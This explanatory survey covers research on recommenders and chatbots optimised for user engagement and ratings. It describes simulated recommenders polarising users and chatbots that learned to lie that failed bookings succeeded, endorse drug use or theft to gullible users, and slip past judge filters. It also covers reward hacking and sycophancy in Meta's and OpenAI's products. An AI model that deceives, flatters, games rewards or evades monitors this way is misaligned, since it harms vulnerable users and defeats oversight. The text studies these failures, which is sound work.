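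In one experiment, learners played a game against their own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic learner should still defect, because it ignores the later gain. With ordinary training and the discount factor γ set to 0, which gives future rewards no weight, almost all learners defected.

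The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the learners often cooperated, although each one's training still had γ = 0. Those that happened to cooperate tended to score better, so the selection step copied them. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed the test even without selection, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that cooperates on one move has usually cooperated on the move before, so the algorithm credited the current move with points that the previous one had earned.

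Krueger and colleagues also simulated a toy news site. They assumed that showing an article always raises a user's interest in its topic, and that users return more often when the top article interests them more. Selection among 20 recommenders improved accuracy faster than training without it, but it also changed the readership and its interests faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Because these changes are built into the simulation, it shows that selection can speed them up, but not that real readers would change this way.

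As a remedy, the researchers rotated learners through copies of the environment, so that any investment one learner made would benefit a different learner. This worked in the game but not on the news site.

Keeping whichever version of a recommender does best in a user test is also a form of selection. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test on Pinterest that counted return visits, with about 12 million users in each group. Choosing versions this way favours effects that take weeks to appear, even if each version only predicts the next click. But choosing between two versions is much weaker selection than repeatedly copying the best of 20, so any such effect would probably build up slowly.

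### A simulation of user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for when a recommender increases its future reward by changing what its users prefer or believe. Tampering is learnable if the system can influence users' preferences and would get more reward by doing so. A trained system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something it would not have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences.

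Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows each user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point per click. With the discount factor γ at 0.999, the last click is worth almost as much as the first. The five users range from strong left to strong right. The strong-left user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Each right-wing article shown to a left-wing user tends to raise their chance of clicking on left-wing ones, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this backlash on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more polarised.

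The recommender trained with Q-learning learned a three-stage strategy. For the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, it showed mainly left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks but strengthened the user's left-wing tastes. For the rest of the session it showed mainly left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no way to polarise centrists, so it recommended articles that matched their existing preferences. It used the same strategy with users it had not been trained on.

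A much simpler recommender earned a similar number of clicks. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever had the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training runs kept producing the manipulative strategy even though a safer one earned nearly as many clicks. The result also suggests that a company could give up the manipulative strategy without losing many clicks, at least in this simulation.

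The simulated users are unusually easy to manipulate because they never leave, however many articles they dislike, and nothing outside the feed affects them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) instead models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. A strategy that depends on showing about ten unwelcome articles in a row would be harder to use on such people.

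### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose checking a new recommender before release by simulating how it would change users' preferences. The simulation uses a model trained on records of what users saw and chose.

They compare the result with two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the user's "natural" preferences, meaning those the user would develop if a recommender picked items at random. In training, the system earns credit for each item under the user's current preferences and under both baselines:

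r(current) + ν₁r(initial) + ν₂r(natural)

The two ν values set the strength of the penalty. In the example with two items, suppose both ν values are 1 and natural preferences are the same as initial ones. The neutral item then scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 a round. The polarising item scores 0.9 a round at first and 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.4 once the user has changed. Over ten rounds, the neutral item is now ahead by 15.0 to 12.5.

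The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. These users drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Their choices are less random in two regions of the circle, so a system can earn more by moving their preferences there. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the same items under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences |
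|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but from items that users would have found worthless at the start. The myopic system shifted preferences in the same direction, though less strongly. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines but reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%. That is a large loss for a business that counts gains of a fraction of a percent as successes, though Carroll and colleagues call it slight.

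These figures come from tests in which the researchers had full access to the simulated users. When they used their learned model instead, the penalised system still ranked above the unpenalised one, but the unpenalised system's combined score was estimated at 7.2 when the true figure was 3.4. A company using such a model could therefore underestimate the harm. Carroll and colleagues also say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ.

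### How far ahead real recommenders plan

These results matter for live feeds only if real systems count rewards over a long enough period, and most have not. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), which covers Spotify's podcasts, says that developers "almost invariably" train recommenders on short-term metrics. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026), Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues still describe short-sighted training as typical for the systems that pick candidates. They add that even some reinforcement learning systems learn to agree with a ranking model instead of maximising long-term reward. Their music recommender counts rewards over one listening session, with γ at 0.9. At that value, the polarising item would still earn more reward over ten rounds, about 3.9 compared with 3.3, if ten songs were enough to change someone's taste.

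YouTube has used a policy that adds up rewards over 4 to 10 hours. The policy was one of many components, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that it changed watch time by less than 1% in live tests.

The Chinese video app Kuaishou plans further ahead. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that learns to shorten the time until people reopen the app. Its γ is 0.95 per session, so the return after ten more sessions still counts about 60% as much as the next one. In a live test, people opened the app 0.45% more often, and Kuaishou launched the system. Spotify's model predicts on how many of the next 60 days a listener will come back to a podcast, according to *Impatient Bandits* (2025). In one test, the method increased listening time from recommendations by 81% for affected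 users.

Pinterest uses a shortcut because, as Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and has to handle a huge number of possible recommendations. They instead looked for behaviour within a session that predicts whether people will return, such as saving posts or exploring chains of related ones, and rewarded the ranking models for leading to it. A system like this can favour content that brings people back even though the system does no planning.

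Some live systems therefore have horizons long enough for a shift in users' preferences to increase their reward. It is less clear whether they could find a strategy for causing such a shift. Kuaishou's system sets the ranking weights on eight predicted reactions and doesn't choose videos one by one, so it has less room for a plan like the three-stage one. Spotify's method assumes that the benefit of recommendations comes from building habits with particular shows. Retention figures can't settle the question, because people may return more often either because a service got better or because it changed what they want. The shift in opinions on X can't settle it either, because a feed that ranks by immediate reactions can change people without a strategy for doing so.

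### Followers as an investment

An AI agent that posts faces a similar choice. Its audience is part of the state, and each post can change how many people see the next one.

Take an agent with 1,000 followers whose plain posts earn 50 reactions a round. Bait earns only 40 at first, but it enlarges the audience by 10% a round, and reactions grow in proportion. Over ten rounds, the totals are:

plain posts: 50 × 10 = 500

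bait: 40 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹) ≈ 637

Over three rounds plain posts would win by 150 to about 132, and bait takes the lead in the sixth round.

The agent can do better by mixing bait and plain posts. The first bait post gets 10 fewer reactions than a plain post would, but it brings in 100 followers, who add 5 reactions to each later plain post, so two plain posts make up the loss. The same proportions hold as the audience grows. One of the best plans is to post bait for seven rounds and then post plainly to about 1,949 followers for the last three, which gets about 672 reactions in total. The agent stops posting bait when too few rounds remain for new followers to produce a net gain.

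This is growth-seeking. It arises when an agent's reward adds up reactions over many posts, even if nobody rewards follower counts directly. A myopic agent would post plainly, but if its owner kept copying the accounts that grew fastest, selection could bring the incentive back, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' game.

The result depends on the assumed numbers. Bait may drive away existing followers, the people it attracts may ignore plain posts, and growth of 10% a round can't continue forever. The result also depends on the reward. If the agent were rewarded for reactions per follower instead of total reactions, plain posts would score higher in every round, at 5% compared with 4% for bait.

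### Which changes are bad?

Teachers, friends and good books change people's preferences too, so a rule against all influence would forbid a lot of useful help. Whether a change is good by the user's own preferences can depend on whether we use their preferences from before or after it. In the example with two items, ten rounds of the polarising item are worth 3.0 by the user's initial preferences, 6.5 by the preferences of each moment and 8.0 by the final ones. The neutral item is worth 5.0, so it is better only by the initial preferences.

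In an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob never wants to see conspiracy content until he has been shown it, and then he always does. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him the content and gains 100 each time after that, so it comes out ahead within three steps. These numbers don't show whether the system is manipulating Bob. They could be the same if the content were piano lessons that he disliked at first and later loved, and most people would approve of that.

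The paper compares eight standards for judging what a system does to its users:

| Standard | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | Rewards a system for making users easier to satisfy |
| The user's final preferences | Approves any manipulation that the user ends up endorsing |
| The user's initial preferences | Holds people to views they may outgrow |
| The preferences the user would have had without the system | Leaves no credit for helping people improve on them |
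| Preferences at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| The next step only | Still allows clickbait and makes systems less capable |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| At least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the user could have | May allow only doing nothing |

A system can be rewarded for changing a user's preferences even if it is scored only by the initial ones. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system scored only by his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

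The natural baseline from the 2022 paper has another problem on a real platform. A random recommender can only show existing posts, and many of the people who write them have learned what the current ranking promotes. If those posts are angry, a drift towards anger will look natural. Holding users to their initial preferences avoids this, but Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that it would poorly serve anyone who develops an interest in politics independently of the feed.

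Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive standard, but they are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without one. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest not using reinforcement learning in the part of a recommender that represents users, and using it only in parts that represent other interests, such as those of content creators. But creators also gain from a larger and more eager audience, so long-term planning on their behalf could bring back the incentive to change users.

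## Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings

A recommender can only choose among existing items, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so training can push it towards saying whatever earns the best rating. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users to see what they would learn. Companies have a reason to train on user ratings, because users give them for free, while annotators have to be paid.

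The study is about feedback gaming, which means getting good ratings by exploiting weaknesses in the people who give them. Unlike user tampering, it doesn't require changing people's preferences. Someone who already wants to hear that one more cigarette will do no harm may reward a chatbot for saying so.

### The training loop

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. Each round of training had four steps:

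1. The chatbot talked to simulated users. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written about 128,000 opening situations for these conversations.
2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers used the average of its possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, so equal chances of an 8 and a 9 counted as 8.5.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Out of 160 conversations, that makes ten good examples and ten bad ones.
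4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) adjusted the chatbot's weights to make replies like the good examples more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely.

The updated chatbot then began the next round, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

KTO suits this kind of data because it needs only a good or bad label for each reply. Many other methods need two replies to the same message and a record of which one is better, which users rarely provide. For a reply y to a message x, KTO calculates

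r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π is the model in training and π_ref is an earlier copy of it. A positive r means that training has made the reply more likely. KTO compares r with a reference point z, roughly the average of r over the model's own replies. It then tries to increase σ(β(r − z)) for good replies and σ(β(z − r)) for bad ones. The constant β sets how strongly the model reacts, and σ is an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, so a reply whose probability has already changed a lot has little further effect. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, after whom the method is named, argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

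The chatbot had no examples of harmful replies to copy, so it had to produce slightly more indulgent replies by chance. KTO then made the well-rated ones more likely. The choice of algorithm seems to matter little, since an earlier version that only imitated the best conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

### What the chatbots learned in four settings

In the first experiments, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. The researchers trained a separate chatbot in each of four settings. The table shows each chatbot's average rating before and after training.

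| Setting | Chatbot replies per conversation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking help | 2 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Advice on risky actions | 2 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Political questions | 1 | 6.8 | 9.6 |

Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved well, except in some of its advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

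In therapy talk, users described a problem such as gambling, drug use or violent anger, hoping the chatbot would approve of it, and the trained chatbot did. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction asked about taking medication from work to sell. The chatbot called this "borrowing against your future winnings" and advised her on how to do it unnoticed.

In booking help, the chatbot tries to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but its booking tool always fails. The user can't see the error and gives lower ratings to a chatbot that mentions it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. At other times it cast doubt on the user's plans, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

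The users who ask for advice on risky actions are undecided about, for example, trying online gambling or skipping their medication. If they go ahead, the simulation has them enjoy it, and they may then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers. When an organ transplant patient asked about missing a dose of the drug that prevents rejection, the chatbot suggested taking a little break. This setting comes closest to user tampering, because the chatbot gets better ratings later by influencing what the user does now.

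The chatbot learned to guess users' political views from the wording of their questions and agree with those views, however extreme. This is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or their interests. The chatbot was already fairly sycophantic before training.

Some of these habits carried over to other settings. The chatbot trained only on risky actions also lied about bookings, and its average rating in that setting was 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the original model.

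### When only 2% of users are gameable

Probably not everyone would give ratings like these, because many people who talk to a therapist would value a difficult truth more than an excuse. The researchers therefore divided the therapy-talk users into two groups. Gameable users still rewarded approval of their harmful behaviour, while the others rewarded help in stopping it. The chatbot also saw notes about each user, similar to the memory some commercial chatbots keep. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

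Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating everyone else appropriately. In one test, the researchers gave it two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The versions differed only in character traits. The chatbot encouraged the independent Mateo to look for the causes of his anger. It told the gullible one that his staff and family were at fault and that his wife should be more submissive.

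The ratings show why training leads to this result. The next table gives each user group's average rating of three chatbots, and the last column combines these ratings for a population in which 2% of users are gameable.

| Chatbot | Gameable users | Other users | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Trained on gameable users only | 8.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

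A chatbot that approved of everything would get very low ratings overall, because 98% of users dislike that behavior. But a chatbot that can tell gameable users from the rest can give each group the replies that group rates highest, so it can flatter the gameable users without lowering its ratings from the others.

Raising gameable users' ratings from 4.3 to 6.5 adds only 0.04 points to the combined average, so a company that tracked the average would hardly notice. The model can still learn what raises those users' ratings if training includes enough examples. The researchers' blog post, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, argues that the number of examples from gameable users probably matters more than their share, since a language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training text.

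The chatbot also needs a reliable way to recognise gameable users. Suppose it must choose between behaving like the first chatbot in the table and behaving like the second, and that p is the chance that a user is gameable. Approving of harmful behaviour earns a higher rating on average when

8.6p + 1.4(1 − p) > 4.3p + 6.8(1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 56%. To raise the chance from 2% to that level, a trait would have to be about 60 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. The simulation made this easy by giving the two groups opposite traits. Real people are harder to classify, so a chatbot in use might target a small group less accurately or not at all.

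A chatbot can also learn to target users by cues other than gullibility. In follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable. When the groups differed only in favourite colour, the chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had with the gullible traits. In another version, all users opened with the same kinds of messages and the chatbot had no notes, so it had to judge from how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and, by mistake, in 20% of those with the others, who would have given such replies a low rating.

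### Safety data and judge models

The researchers first tried mixing examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the training data. The conversations in those datasets may have been too different from the ones in which the chatbot was learning to cause harm.

They then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to keep harmful conversations out of the training data. They tried giving the judge a short instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale. In another version, they used some of the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version eliminated it, and none was clearly the best.

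The blog post gives two reasons for this. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned from the milder ones that remained. Suppose a judge accepts replies with a harm score of up to 2 out of 5, and users prefer those that score 2 to those that score 1. Training then moves the chatbot towards more indulgent replies, and the accepted examples don't show it where to stop. It can end up producing replies that score 4 or 5 without having trained on any.

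A better judge wouldn't solve that problem, because this one's decisions were mostly correct. But a developer tracking its decisions could hardly have missed that something was wrong, because the share of therapy conversations it rejected rose to almost 100% during training.

In booking help and advice on risky actions, the judge missed much of the harm, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the booking errors and that hiding an error counted as deception. Using the judge in training did stop the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but the chatbot steered users away from booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to an international film festival but was unsure about reading subtitles. A chatbot trained without the judge claimed to have found the details of the pass. The one trained with it said that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a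 shorter film first, so the user may never discover that the tool had failed.

In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole. The judge blocked one way of getting good ratings, but training still rewarded hiding errors, and the chatbot learned another way. More accurate ratings would address the cause. For example, a company could ask for a rating after the user has had a chance to check the booking. That wouldn't help much with the nudging, since a user who decides not to book has nothing to check.

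Researchers have since tried other methods. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) mentions training with rewards that specifically target deception and using signals from a model's self-monitoring.

### Why standard tests missed the harm

Developers often check a new model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Williams and colleagues ran their chatbots on three. The first measures how much a user's hint about the answer to a quiz question changes the model's accuracy. The second measures whether the model gives a poem, argument or maths solution more favourable feedback when the user claims to like it or to have written it. In the third, the model completes each sentence 25 times, and the benchmark counts the sentences that produce at least one toxic completion. Higher scores are worse on all three.

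| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

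The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original model on every test. The test questions contain no notes about gullible users, so they never trigger the behaviour. The chatbot that lied about bookings scored the same as before training, since none of the tests involves a failed tool. Adding safety data to the therapy-talk training produced the best scores in the table for toxicity and for sycophancy in answers, but the harmful behaviour remained, so these scores could give a developer false confidence.

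One commenter on the blog post asked what would happen if developers included the traits of gameable users when running the benchmarks. The researchers expected much worse scores and thought the test would take few resources. But a developer would have to know which traits mattered, and might not think to include one like favourite colour. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting the chatbot's replies to the kinds of conversations it trained on, which usually only the company that trained it can do.

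### How the chatbots justified their replies

The chatbots had not written out any reasoning during training, but the researchers later asked a therapy-talk chatbot to reason in a hidden scratchpad before each reply. In one conversation, the user, Pedro, is addicted to methamphetamine, has been clean for three days and is so exhausted that he fears losing his job. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, it reasoned that it had a duty to help him feel worthy and hopeful, and that the drug was the way to do this. It planned not to mention the drug's harmful effects. When the notes described him as willing to examine his addiction, it planned to help him stay clean.

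Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, the psychological term for building a case for a conclusion one already favours. The chatbot nearly always argued that the harmful advice was good for the user, and only rarely wrote about exploiting someone's weakness. In an extreme test, the notes included a warning that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The researchers generated 20 replies, and the chatbot's reasoning led it to advise against taking the drug in only one.

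In the scratchpad, the chatbot plans how to influence the user and what to conceal. If this reasoning reflects how the chatbot arrives at its replies, it is evidence of intent in the functional sense that Carroll, Chan and colleagues use. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produces its answer. Because the chatbot's explanations were otherwise vague, the researchers also used what they call a "very extreme" prompt, which told it to keep asking why it had its goals. That prompt may have produced some of the elaborate justifications.

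Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found a similar pattern in models that did write out their reasoning during training. They used much the same method to reward a behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, and then gave the model written principles that forbade it. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and twisted their meaning to justify doing so. Its arguments also misled a small model checking its replies, which approved some that it had correctly rejected when it saw only the final answer. A more capable checker was rarely misled. The rewards didn't come from simulated users, so the study supports the finding about reasoning but doesn't test feedback gaming.

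### Simulated users and real ones

The researchers gave the simulated users the weaknesses that the chatbots exploited. In the overspending version of therapy talk, they told the rating model that a gameable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". In booking help, they told it that the user doesn't like errors, and told the chatbot that the user wouldn't know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it. It isn't surprising, then, that approval and concealment earned high ratings. The experiments with only gameable users mainly show how quickly such ratings can override a model's safety training, and can't show how often real users would give them.

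The results for targeting, filtering and benchmarks are more informative, because the chatbot had no instructions to treat users differently or get past the judge. They also depend less on how typical the simulated users are. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users with similar habits would be enough to produce similar results, although the chatbot would still have to recognise those users.

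The researchers repeated the experiments with three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion weights, and harmful behaviour increased in those too. However, all of these models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, which is another limitation. A stronger model might be better at recognising gameable users and influencing them subtly, but its safety training might also be harder to override.

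Training over as many as ten exchanges did not cause significantly more harm than training over one or two. The researchers attribute this to their method, which became unstable over longer conversations, so it remains unclear whether planning further ahead makes manipulation worse. A short horizon does not prevent feedback gaming, however. Therapy conversations ended after a single reply and still produced some of the most harmful behaviour.

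Williams and colleagues cite some evidence from real people. In another 2024 study, by Jiaxin Wen and others, training on human feedback led models to mislead the people evaluating their answers to factual and coding questions. Those evaluators worked for the researchers, and the stakes were low.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to search 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They were looking for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could give the user false beliefs, or if the user hands over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot. The most common severe form, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Often the chatbot confirmed something the user already believed, such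 as that they were being persecuted. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average in some cases where harm had visibly occurred, such as when users regretted sending a message the chatbot had written. This is consistent with the idea that people rate validation highly before they learn how it harms them. However, the people who rate conversations may differ from other users, and some of the conversations may have been helpful despite the risk.

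Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model but didn't train a chatbot on these ratings. A preference model predicts which replies people will prefer, and its scores can serve as the reward when training a chatbot. Developers had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes scored the reply with more disempowerment potential higher. A chatbot trained on its scores would get no consistent signal to avoid such replies.

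## Live products trained on user reactions: Meta and OpenAI

Williams and colleagues decided in advance what their simulated users would like, but Meta and OpenAI have trained models on the reactions of real people and then tested those models in products with millions of users. The companies' papers and posts describe the gains and some of the failures, and journalists have reported accounts from OpenAI's staff.

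### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold one of its messages and pick a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained the chatbot to get more hearts. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. Thumbs-up reactions were also linked to continued use, but more weakly. However, people who already enjoy a chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often, so a version that gets more hearts won't necessarily keep more people.

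During training the chatbot writes replies that no user will see, so the developers need a substitute for the user. They used a reward model, a second model that estimates the chance of a heart:

P[Love] = Pr(Love reaction | conversation so far, reply)

Meta trained the reward model on a million examples from live conversations. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so Meta raised the share in the training data to one in ten. On later conversations, the model scored a reply that got a heart above one that didn't about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested each version on users.

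The reward model was less reliable on other qualities. It sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a reply that refuses their request. Filtering the training data barely helped. The model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

Meta therefore combined it with two reward models trained on the choices of expert annotators, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each scored replies to its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Han and colleagues trained three versions, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but with a weight on hearts of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They assigned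 users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
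| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to 280 more hearts per million replies. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero, so the difference between two scores is more informative. Under the standard training method for models that score replies, a difference of d means that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring reply with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). If Meta left the scores on their original scale, the loss was modest, since annotators would prefer the version with no weight on hearts to the aggressive one roughly 56% of the time, and to the moderate one 52% of the time.

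Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the gain in hearts came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Their figures don't quite support this, since the rate of unsafe replies rose by more than a tenth in both versions, although they give no margin of error for it.

The aggressive version also started saying goodbye when nobody was leaving. People often give a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. When one user typed gibberish several times, the chatbot answered each message with "Bye!" and good wishes. Han and colleagues give "Bye! Sending Love!" as a typical example. Both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the version that wasn't.

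This fairly harmless kind of reward hacking pushed the chatbot towards ending conversations, which Han and colleagues suspect would reduce engagement in the long run. The effect of an engagement signal depends on when people react, so it doesn't always make a product more absorbing.

The change in tone could matter more. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship conversations. People in these conversations may be lonely or upset, and although they may welcome warmth, it can also replace advice they need. The paper reports no test of whether the chatbot had become more sycophantic.

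To limit the farewells, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness, instead of adding the rewards together. A "bye" could then earn credit at the end of a conversation but not in answer to gibberish.

### Clicks for AdLlama

When advertisers on Facebook type the text of an ad, Meta's Text Generation tool offers them rewritten versions. They can run up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system shows the best performers more often. The tool's first models imitated curated ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a new model, AdLlama, trained to write text that people click on.

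Even before the tool existed, advertisers tested several human-written texts for the same ad. These tests gave Meta about seven million pairs of ads that differed only in their main text, with each ad seen at least 2,000 times. The researchers labelled the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) in each pair as the better one, and trained a reward model on these labels. On new pairs, the model picked the better text only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

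They then used reinforcement learning to maximise

reward − β × (distance from the starting model) − α × (length of the text)

where β and α set the size of the penalties. The length penalty was there because the model otherwise tended to write too much. The score from the reward model kept rising as training went on, but after a certain point the text became irrelevant or repetitive. The researchers chose a version from before the decline, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small set of human ratings.

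The live test ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024. Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an improved imitation model, and they created about 640,000 ad variations. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama (about 3.3%, compared with 3.1%). The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for this increase of less than 1% to about 13%. Dividing all clicks by all views, without adjusting for differences between advertisers, gives a larger gap (3.44% compared with 3.04%).

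Advertisers with AdLlama also created more variations, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8 for those without it, but they didn't create more ads. Some of the extra clicks may therefore have come from giving the delivery system more texts to choose from, even if the typical text was no better.

Jiang and colleagues recorded clicks, views and the numbers of ads and variations, but did not measure whether the ads were accurate. They call purchases the true goal, but didn't use them because they are too rare to give a clear signal. The limitations they list concern creativity, following an advertiser's instructions and the variety of ads on the platform, but not truthfulness.

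Their example ad is for a bookshop and invites people to spend the weekend with a new book. If the model added "half price until Sunday", the ad would probably attract more clicks whether or not the shop had a sale, and the reward would be the same either way. PushGen held off training on clicks because of a similar worry about misleading notifications. An advertiser must select each AdLlama variation before it runs and should notice an invented sale. But advertisers want clicks too, so they may let an exaggeration through. The test can't show whether AdLlama made ads less accurate.

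Meta trained AdLlama once, on ads that people had written. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding the results of the model's own ads to later rounds of training, so that it could find formats missing from the original data. It could also find misleading wording that no human advertiser had tried.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised everything. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, *New York Times*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

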